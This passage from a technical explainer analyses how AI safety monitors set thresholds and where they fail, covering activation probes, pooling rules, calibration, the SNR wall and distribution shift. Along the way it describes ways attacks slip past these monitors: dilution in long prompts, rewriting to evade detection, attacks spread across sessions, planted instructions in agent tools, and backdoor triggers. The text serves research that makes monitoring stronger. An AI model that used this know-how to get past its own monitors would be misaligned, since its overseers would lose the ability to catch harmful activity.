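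A rolling mean is a low-pass filter with $w$ equal coefficients. As with the pressure filter, a long window smooths out noise but can hide a short event.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, and the other 9,980 score −1 each. The mean score over the whole text is (100 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.988, almost the same as for a harmless text. A 10-token window that fits inside the request has a mean of 5. The table compares this text with one in which the 20 tokens are scattered at least ten tokens apart, and with a harmless text in which a single word scores 5.

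| Pooling rule | 20 harmful tokens together | 20 harmful tokens scattered | One harmless token scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.988 | −0.988 | −0.999 |
| Maximum of 10-token means | 5.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Highest single token | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a threshold of zero, the mean misses both harmful texts. The highest single token and the exponential moving average catch both but also raise a false alarm. The 10-token window raises no false alarm and catches the request when its tokens are together, but misses it when they are scattered.

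A longer window also responds later. As the 20 harmful tokens arrive, the mean over a 10-token window rises above zero at the second token, and the mean over a 100-token window does so at the seventeenth. The mean over a 200-token window never rises above −0.4.

Cunningham and colleagues smoothed their probe's scores because one token with a spuriously high score could otherwise flag a whole exchange. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) likewise finds that taking the maximum across tokens is more sensitive to outliers than taking the mean. In its tests, the last token alone worked best for detecting text about environmental matters, while the maximum worked best for social and governance matters, so no pooling rule is best for every task.

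### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on their cyberattack probes, which read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including conversations that become harmful over several turns and prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by adding code from public repositories to short requests. Some requests were ordinary coding questions and others were attacks, which they placed at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

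They compared several ways of pooling. An attention probe takes a weighted mean and learns to compute the weights from the activations, so it can give suspicious tokens more influence. The benefit shrinks as the text gets longer. In the example above, if each harmful token had 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the weighted mean would rise from −0.988 to about zero. In a text of a million tokens with the same 20 harmful ones, it would be back at −0.988.

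One of their new designs, MultiMax, has several scoring functions, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. The design they chose for further tests, the "max of rolling means attention probe", takes a weighted mean within each 10-token window and then the maximum over all windows. They also searched for new designs with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search produced a variant of MultiMax.

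Each probe's threshold is the one that minimised a weighted error on separate validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The last column of the table gives the same weighted error on the test data.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
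|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
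| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a prompt to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The linear probe that takes the mean caught 86% of short attacks and fewer than 1% of long ones. The exponential moving average solved that problem, but its false-positive rate rose from 1% on ordinary short prompts to 13.6% on long ones. Each additional position is another chance for a maximum to exceed the threshold by accident. MultiMax had the same weakness, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging within short windows before taking the maximum kept both missed attacks and false positives low.

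Kramár and colleagues present MultiMax partly as a remedy for attention probes that raise too many false alarms on long prompts. But in their main results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and instead missed 87.9% of long attacks. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, so the design could handle them but had not learned to from short examples.

Some of the differences in the table are less certain than they look. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. When they resampled these runs, the selected probe beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. AlphaEvolve also received feedback from some long prompts during its search, so its probe's result does not purely reflect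 generalisation from short ones. After the researchers removed long attacks that overlapped with the training data, only 436 remained for evaluation, so a difference of one percentage point represents at most about four prompts.

The comparison may also be unfair to linear probes. On public datasets, the paper's own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.944 for a similar method in earlier work. The researchers attribute this gap to training settings that suited larger probes. Those settings may account for some of the linear probes' errors, but they cannot explain why mean pooling failed specifically on long prompts.

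The error rates also depend on how heavily the operator weights each kind of error. Cutting the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its earlier value raised the share of long attacks that the rolling-means design missed from 3.0% to 10.0%, and lowered its false-positive rate on long prompts from 1.2% to 0.4%.

The new pooling rules helped more with some kinds of shift than others. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten attacks. On public datasets where training and test texts came from the same source, the plain attention probe did about as well as any other design, so window pooling is most useful when the monitored texts are much longer than the training texts.

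### Isolated words and diluted attacks

Taking the maximum over short windows can still give too much influence to a few words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons raised false alarms when harmless expert discussions used the same technical terms. They therefore trained a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long, instead of on the highest alone. If $\bar z_t$ is the mean score of the window ending at token $t$ and $\mathcal T_8$ contains the positions of the eight highest, the text's score in training is

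$$z=\frac18\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_8}\bar z_t.$$

They also penalised uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the two changes together raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong baselines that also score text as it arrives, though the baseline AUROC was already 97.40%.

Eight high-scoring windows may represent fewer than eight separate pieces of evidence, because windows that end at neighbouring tokens share 15 of their 16 tokens. A single very high score therefore raises 16 windows. The method helped less on general high-stakes conversations, where it sometimes did slightly worse than the best existing probe. Those texts averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the weapons texts, and He and colleagues suggest that short texts contain less sustained evidence to combine. They add that the general datasets defined harm more loosely, so length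 may not be the only reason.

Dilution also affects monitors that read text directly. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested detectors of malicious instructions hidden in legal contracts. When passages that the detectors flagged in isolation were placed inside a document, the detectors flagged them as little as 2% of the time. Among the language models Kramár and colleagues tested, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

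A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, does not solve this. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a language model searched logs for attacks spread over several sessions. The logs were at most 133,000 tokens long and fit within its million-token context window, but it still missed attacks among the harmless entries. It caught more of them when an earlier step selected a limited part of the log for it to read. That step is itself a filter, and the monitor cannot recover evidence that the filter leaves out.

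### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade can reduce a probe's errors without a change to its pooling. Kramár and colleagues built one from their selected probe and a language model, with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. If the probe's score is $s$, the decision is

$$\begin{cases}\text{harmless} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2,\\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

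To choose the thresholds, they started from a policy that sent every validation request to the language model. They then reassigned requests to the probe from the two ends of its score range, starting with whichever end added less error per language-model call avoided. Reassigning a request can reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. This improvement depends on which requests the cascade sends to Flash. If it sent a random 8%, its expected error would be 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. Sending requests with intermediate probe scores works better because the probe makes more of its mistakes on them.

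The size of the benefit is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap, and the paper gives the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in its main comparison but about 3% in an appendix. The cascade also cannot correct an attack that the probe confidently classifies as harmless, because the language model never receives it. If the first stage took the mean over all tokens, the 20-token request in the example would score −0.988, and the cascade would clear it without a second check if the lower threshold were above that score.

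## Why does an alarm threshold miss the false-alarm rate it was set for?

Engineers usually choose a threshold with a calibration set, which is a set of cases they run the monitor on before deployment. For a false-positive rate of 5%, they pick the score that 5% of the harmless calibration cases exceed. The rate in use can still be higher than 5%, even if the traffic never changes. The calibration set may be too small, the engineers may have counted alarms per step when users experience them per task, or they may know the normal background only approximately.

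### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the usual method of setting a threshold. They drew harmless scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and harmful scores from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. In each of 1,000 data sets, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the roughly 500 harmless scores exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the measured rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

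The false-alarm rate tends to be further from its target when the threshold is set from fewer harmless cases. If an engineer has 100 harmless cases and sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score, five cases (5%) exceed it, but the true false-alarm rate lies between about 2.6% and 10.2% nine times out of ten.

A more careful engineer decides how large a risk $\delta$ of exceeding the limit $\alpha$ is acceptable. The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest score among the $n$ harmless calibration cases. Let $c$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if every calibration case scored below $c$. Each case does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so if the cases are independent, the engineer needs

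$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this is log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 cases.

| Limit on the false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number is roughly 3 divided by the limit. A monitor that screens a million requests a day needs a very low false-positive rate, and therefore tens of thousands of cases that somebody has confirmed to be harmless. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for the 10% limit, but their formula gives 29; 45 is the number for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.)

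A threshold set with the minimum number of cases can miss harmful cases unnecessarily. With 59 cases, the true false-positive rate at the highest score averages 1/60, or 1.7%, well below the 5% the operator would have accepted. In the simulated distributions, a threshold with a 1.7% rate catches only 45% of harmful cases, compared with 64% for one with a rate of exactly 5%.

More calibration cases allow a lower threshold. If the engineer uses the $r$-th highest score, the threshold is too low only if fewer than $r$ cases scored above $c$, which has probability

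$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The engineer picks the largest $r$ that keeps this at or below $\delta$. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this procedure, as does *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of activation probes. The calibration sets in Gao's study show the benefit of a larger sample. The average true rate in the table is $r/(n+1)$.

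| Harmless calibration cases | Threshold for a 5% limit | Average true rate | Threshold for a 10% limit | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | Highest score | 1.4% | 3rd highest | 4.3% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 5th highest | 5.0% |
| 372 | 12th highest | 3.2% | 28th highest | 7.5% |

The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases are independent of each other, come from the same distribution as the cases in use, and were not used to train the monitor. Tong and colleagues call the requirement of independent, identically distributed cases a limitation of their method.

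### Tied scores

These probabilities are exact only if no two cases can have the same score. Suppose a language model monitor rates each request from 1 to 10, and 3% of harmless requests get a 9 or 10 while another 7% get an 8. The false-positive rate is 3% if the monitor raises an alarm above 8, and 10% if it raises one at 8 or above. No threshold gives a rate of 5%, and writing "at least 8" instead of "more than 8" in the code roughly triples the number of false alarms.

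Gao shows that the guarantee still holds when there are ties if the monitor raises an alarm only when a score strictly exceeds the threshold, because ties can then only lower the actual false-alarm rate. Gao's code originally raised alarms on equal scores too. Correcting it changed none of the results, because no test score equalled a threshold.

A monitor can hit 5% exactly by raising some alarms at random. The classical Neyman–Pearson test, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes, always raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold and raises one with a fixed probability when the score equals the threshold. In the example, it would raise an alarm on two sevenths of the requests that score 8, for a total false-alarm rate of 3% + 2% = 5%. Two users who sent the same request could then get different answers.

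### Alarms per step and alarms per task

An agent may take ten steps to finish a task, with a monitor scoring every step. If an alarm at any step stops the task, false alarms affect the user per task, regardless of how the engineers counted them. The alarm unit is the unit in which false alarms are counted and affect the user, which here is the task.

Suppose that each step of a harmless task raises a false alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ steps pass without an alarm with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the false-positive rate per task is

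$$R=1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 5% per step, ten steps give $1-0.95^{10}=40.1\%$.

Steps of the same task often resemble each other, so their alarms are rarely independent. Two limits hold regardless. An alarm at any particular step is also an alarm for the task, so $R$ is at least $p$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so $R$ is at most $np$:

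$$p\le R\le\min(1,np).$$

| Steps in the task | 5% per step, any dependence | 5% per step, independent | 1% per step, independent | 0.1% per step, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% to 25% | 22.6% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% to 50% | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 5% to 100% | 64.2% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step raises about 500 false alarms over a thousand harmless ten-step tasks. These alarms interrupt about 50 tasks if every affected task raises ten, but about 500 if each raises only one. A test that scores single steps gives the same result in both cases, and Gao points out that collecting more data of this kind would not show which case holds.

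To keep the false-alarm rate per task below 5% over ten steps without assuming anything about how alarms depend on each other, the engineer has to hold the rate per step to 0.5%. Assuming independence raises this limit only to 0.51%. If alarms cluster within tasks, both limits are stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses detections it could have made. The engineer can avoid this by taking the highest score in each harmless task and choosing the threshold from these maxima, which already reflect any clustering.

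The calibration set then has to contain enough tasks. Fifty-nine ten-step tasks supply only 59 independent cases, even though their 590 scores would seem to be plenty for a 1% limit per step. Treating requests from the same user, or several attempts at the same task, as independent overcounts cases in the same way.

### Good rankings and poor alarms

A correctly calibrated threshold can still be useless if the monitor confuses harmful cases with the most suspicious-looking harmless ones. The AUROC can be high despite this because it counts every pair of a harmful and a harmless case equally. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.92, but the monitor detects nothing at any false-positive rate below 8%.

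Gao found a similar result on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents whose tools return text in which an attacker has planted instructions. After the agent, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, received the planted text and before it acted again, the monitor predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempted each case ten times, and Gao counted alarms per case. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases Gao could score, 75 contained safe attempts, 38 contained unsafe ones, and 31 contained both.

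Gao compared probes with a monitor that used only the visible text. The text monitor combined word statistics with forecasts from a larger language model. Gao set each threshold by the procedure above, using 100 separate calibration cases.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detections, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detections, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.786 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
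| Probe on the last token | 0.803 | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token probe combined | 0.799 | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Probe on the mean over tokens | 0.922 | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The probe that averaged activations over all tokens had by far the highest AUROC but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts and detections over cases. The probe raised no false alarms at either setting, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks within the false-alarm limit, but the calibration data gave no basis for choosing one.

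The other three monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting, raising almost twice as many false alarms as intended. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the harmless test cases evidently tended to score higher. The small size of the calibration set does not explain the excess. For the last-token probe, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should give a true false-alarm rate of about 5% on average and less than 8.9% with 95% confidence. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would have been 0.17%.

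At the 5% setting, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

Gao labels the AgentDojo result "support-insufficient" because the test ended with 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 set beforehand. This shortfall mostly affects the detection rates. Two detections in 38 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 17.8%. The excess of false alarms at the 10% setting was measured on the 75 cases with safe attempts, so the shortfall does not weaken that finding.

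The choice of ten attempts, which suits a system that retries its tasks, matters more. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and recalibrated, the text monitor's false-positive rate at the 10% setting was 8.8%, and it detected 9 of 14 unsafe cases. There are too few cases for a firm comparison, and counting fewer attempts also changes which cases contain an unsafe attempt. Still, the results show that an operator whose agent tries each task once should not rely on rates measured over ten attempts.

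On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, the agent worked in a web program for managing customers, and the monitor predicted whether it would fail its task. The last-token probe's AUROC was 0.874. Gao treated all runs of the same kind of task as one unit, which left 23 harmless calibration units, fewer than the 29 that a 10% limit requires. The lowest limit that 23 units can support at 95% confidence is 12.2%, so Gao set no threshold and reported no operating point. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and its false-positive rate could have been misreported as 0%. There were far more actions than units, with 2,237 scored in the test runs alone.

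Probes did help in Gao's other two settings. One used the high-stakes conversations from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. In the other, the monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request before the model had generated any text.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate, 5% setting | Detection rate, 5% setting | Detection rate, 10% setting |
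|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes conversations | Text and probe | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| Refusals | Text and probe | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 78.2% |

In the high-stakes conversations, adding the probe raised the detection rate at the 5% setting by 26 percentage points but the AUROC by less than 0.02, so the AUROC understated the probe's usefulness here. At the 10% setting, the gain in detection was small enough to be chance. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required. Gao had already seen earlier results on both benchmarks, so these two tests are less strict than the AgentDojo one.

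Training a probe for its operating point can lower its AUROC. On the refusals, Gao trained a version to rank cases well only where the false-positive rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the detection rate at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting, however, cut the detection rate from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao describes the improvement as exploratory.

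The study has a single author, and both agent benchmarks used one layer of one small model. Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so they can't be used to estimate how often probes fail, but they show that a probe with a high AUROC can produce anything from a useful alarm to none.

### A background known only approximately

A monitor of a physical system often has to detect a weak signal in background noise. For example, a microphone in a factory may listen for the hiss of a gas leak. An energy detector squares each of $N$ sound samples, averages them, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold:

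$$T=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N x_i^2.$$

As $N$ grows, $T$ settles at the power of the background noise if there is no leak, and at the noise power plus the power of the hiss if there is one. If the engineers know the noise power exactly, they can set the threshold just above it and detect any leak, however faint, by listening long enough.

Engineers never know the real noise power exactly. Suppose they estimate it at 100 units, accurate to within 1 decibel (dB), which is a factor of 1.26. The true value is then between 79 and 126. An average power of 119 could come from a leak that adds 40 units to the quietest background, or from a louder background with no leak. Taking more samples measures the average more precisely but doesn't show which of the two produced it.

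The general limit follows in the same way. Let the estimated noise power be $\sigma^2$, and the true one anywhere between $\sigma^2/\rho$ and $\rho\sigma^2$.

1. To avoid false alarms over a long measurement in the loudest possible background, the threshold must be at least $\rho\sigma^2$.
2. In the quietest possible background, a signal of power $P$ brings the average to $\sigma^2/\rho+P$.
3. The monitor detects this signal reliably only if $\sigma^2/\rho+P>\rho\sigma^2$, and therefore only if

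$$\frac{P}{\sigma^2}>\rho-\frac1\rho.$$

Tandra and Sahai analysed this limit in 2008 and called it the SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio $P/\sigma^2$. For an uncertainty of 1 dB, the wall is 1.259 − 0.794 = 0.465. The monitor cannot reliably detect a leak with less than 46.5% of the estimated noise power, however long it collects data.

The wall also affects how long the monitor must listen for signals that it can detect. Let $S$ be the signal-to-noise ratio, and let $z_F$ and $z_D$ be the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $F$ and $D$, the false-positive and detection rates. If the noise and the signal are both random and normally distributed, the average has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/N}$ times its mean. A monitor that meets both rates in the worst case then needs

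$$N\approx\frac{2\left[\rho z_F-\left(\tfrac1\rho+S\right)z_D\right]^2}{\left[S-\left(\rho-\tfrac1\rho\right)\right]^2}.$$

When the noise is known exactly, $\rho=1$, and for weak signals the formula then reduces to $2(z_F-z_D)^2/S^2$, as in *Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio Based on Statistical Covariances* (2008). As $S$ falls towards the wall, the denominator approaches zero and $N$ grows without limit. The table gives the number of independent samples needed for a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%.

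| Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise power known exactly | Noise power known to within 1 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 35 | about 130 |
| 0.5 | about 100 | about 22,000 |
| 0.4 | about 150 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | about 1,900 | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | about 173,000 | No number is enough |

If an engineer ignores the uncertainty and sets the threshold just above the estimated background of 100, the false-positive rate depends on the true background. If it is 110, a long measurement raises a false alarm almost every time, and if it is 85, the monitor misses every leak that adds less than 15. Measuring for longer makes both errors more certain.

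Radio engineers have studied this problem because some radios have to check that a channel is free before they transmit. *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008) simulated an energy detector with 0.5 to 2 dB of noise uncertainty and found that its false-alarm rate far exceeded the 10% limit. The detector met the limit when the noise was known exactly, and taking more samples then helped it detect more signals, but extra samples made almost no difference to its detection rate when the noise was uncertain.

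Setting the threshold for the highest possible background noise keeps false alarms within the limit but misses more signals. *Cooperative Sequential Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for OFDM* (2010) did this for an uncertainty in noise power of only 0.33 dB, a factor of 1.08. The detector then caught about 28% of signals at a false-positive rate of 5%. The same detector caught more than 99.9% of signals when the noise power was known and the receiver had a different imperfection.

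Measuring the background more precisely lowers the wall almost in proportion. With 0.1 dB of uncertainty, the wall is 0.046, a tenth of its value at 1 dB. Engineers can also calculate the wall before they build anything. *BCI-Walls* (2022) proposes this for devices that a person controls with electrical signals from the brain. Its method calculates the wall from the lowest and highest noise power in a recording, then checks whether the person's signal is strong enough to exceed it.

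Another option is the maximum-minimum-eigenvalue detector, which does not use the noise power. It compares the strongest and weakest patterns in the received signal. If the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, these patterns have the same strength in a long enough recording, whatever the noise power, so a difference between them indicates a signal. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proved that this detector, which engineers had thought had no wall, does have one if the noise is stronger at some frequencies than at others and the engineers do not know exactly by how much.

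## What happens to the error rates when the traffic or the monitored model changes?

A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only while new harmless cases resemble the calibration set and the monitor scores them the same way. Both conditions can fail after deployment, because users start asking for different things and companies replace the model whose activations a probe reads.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu et al., 2026) distinguishes two failures that can follow such a change. In threshold shift, scores move relative to a fixed threshold, but harmful cases still rank above harmless ones. In ranking collapse, they no longer do. Moving the threshold can repair threshold shift but not ranking collapse, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

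### The two failures in numbers

Take the normal distributions from Tong and colleagues' simulation, with a mean of 0 for harmless scores, 2 for harmful ones and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of $T=2.33$ then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If the harmless scores change to a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the false-positive rate becomes

$$F=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

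where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$.

If the mean rises by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate becomes $1-\Phi(1.83)$, or 3.4%. If the spread also widens by 20%, the threshold is 1.83/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate becomes 6.4%.

AUROC stays at 0.921 if the harmful scores go through the same change, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, does not affect which of two cases scores higher.

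| Change | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37.2% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.921 | 3.4% | 56.9% |
| All scores spread by 20%, then rise by 0.5 | 0.921 | 6.4% | 68.4% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.2% | 20.4% |
| Only the harmful scores fall, to a mean of 0.3 | 0.584 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

An upward shift also raises the detection rate, so an operator who counts only the attacks caught could mistake the shift for an improvement. A downward shift removes most false alarms, but also almost half of the detections. The last row shows a ranking collapse, which an operator who tracks only false alarms would not notice. Catching 37% of harmful cases again would require accepting a false-positive rate of 27%.

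### Changes in traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured threshold shift in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. Four of their five detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth flags improbable text. They set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the false-positive rate of the MTK detector ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four monitored models. On another collection of real prompts, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

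The small calibration set does not explain this. With 200 prompts, chance alone could plausibly raise the rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. MTK also had a lower false-positive rate when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small sample of real prompts. Part of the cause is that MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, and its harmless examples include other Dolly prompts. Dolly prompts therefore get lower scores than real users' prompts, which makes the threshold too low.

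Recalibrating on real prompts brought the false-positive rate close to 5% but lowered the detection rate. With Llama 2 as the monitored model, MTK's false-positive rate fell from 23.6% to 5.4%, and its average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher detection rate had depended on far more false alarms than intended.

For some attacks, a very small shift determines whether the monitor catches them. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of attacks, but it caught 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.090 for the same family when it monitored Llama 3. It ranked the attacks below harmless prompts about nine times out of ten, and changing the threshold cannot correct that ranking.

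Even a change of task can shift a monitor's scores. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a secret trigger. Some services speed up a large model by having a small one draft tokens, which the large one accepts or rejects. The monitor uses the share of accepted tokens as its score and raises an alarm when it is unusually low. On harmless requests, the average share ranged from about 0.68 for summaries to 0.83 for maths problems. A threshold chosen on maths problems could therefore flag many ordinary summaries, though the averages do not show how many false alarms it would raise. The score's ranking of triggered and harmless requests was more reliable, with an AUROC between 0.874 and 1.000 on each of four tasks. Wen and colleagues recommend recalibrating on recent traffic.

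In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) counted such false alarms for a guardrail on AI agents that answer email. The guardrail compares each reply with the messages the agent has retrieved and raises an alarm if they are too similar, since a self-replicating attack may copy itself into the reply. For each of two agent models, Xiao chose a threshold that allowed at most three alarms on 192 harmless replies, and the guardrail raised none on those replies. On 192 new harmless replies, it raised 15 false alarms (7.8%) with one model and 69 (35.9%) with the other.

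For the new replies, Xiao changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the source messages, so the result does not show which change mattered. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, so they were not independent. Half of the test tasks explicitly asked the agent to quote or reuse a text, and the error rates would differ for a mailbox with fewer such requests.

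Better calibration would not have fixed this guardrail, because its scores separated harmful replies from harmless ones poorly. With one of the models, 19 replies passed on a planted instruction that later agents carried out. The guardrail caught 11 of them at its default threshold and only one at the stricter calibrated threshold. The AUROC between these 19 replies and the new harmless ones was 0.644.

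Zhang and colleagues found that probes on models that take both images and text no longer reliably ranked harmful cases above harmless ones when moved to a new benchmark. They trained the probes on one of two safety benchmarks, set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%, and tested them on the other. The false-positive rate was at most 13.6% in one direction but between 55.0% and 79.5% in the other. Recalibrating on harmless cases from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of harmful cases. Even the best threshold the researchers could find using the test labels raised that share to no more than 14.8%. The transferred probes had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

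How the benchmarks label cases helps to explain the collapse. In both, the image alone largely predicts whether a case is harmful, and adding the user's request barely improves the ranking. A probe can therefore do well on one benchmark by learning what its dangerous pictures look like, which may not help on another. Zhang and colleagues compare the transferred probes with probes trained on the new benchmark, which caught 34.4% to 88.9% of harmful cases. The upper end is inflated because many test cases shared a photograph with the training data. On unseen photographs, such probes caught 29.9% to 41.3%, still well above the transferred probes' rates.

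A monitor can still rank inputs well after the data changes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on other kinds of text, including medical records and conversations with chatbots. The best design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets used during development, but the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test data, which probably made ranking easier.

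A high mean AUROC does not show how well a probe performs at a particular threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. The 43% is for a threshold that gives a 1% rate on the test data, so it does not show what false-positive rate a threshold chosen on the synthetic conversations would have had. The researchers could improve the ranking by adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the training data. A high AUROC on one kind of new data is also weak evidence about performance on other kinds, such as the much longer prompts on which some of Google DeepMind's probes missed nearly every attack.

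### Changes in the monitored model

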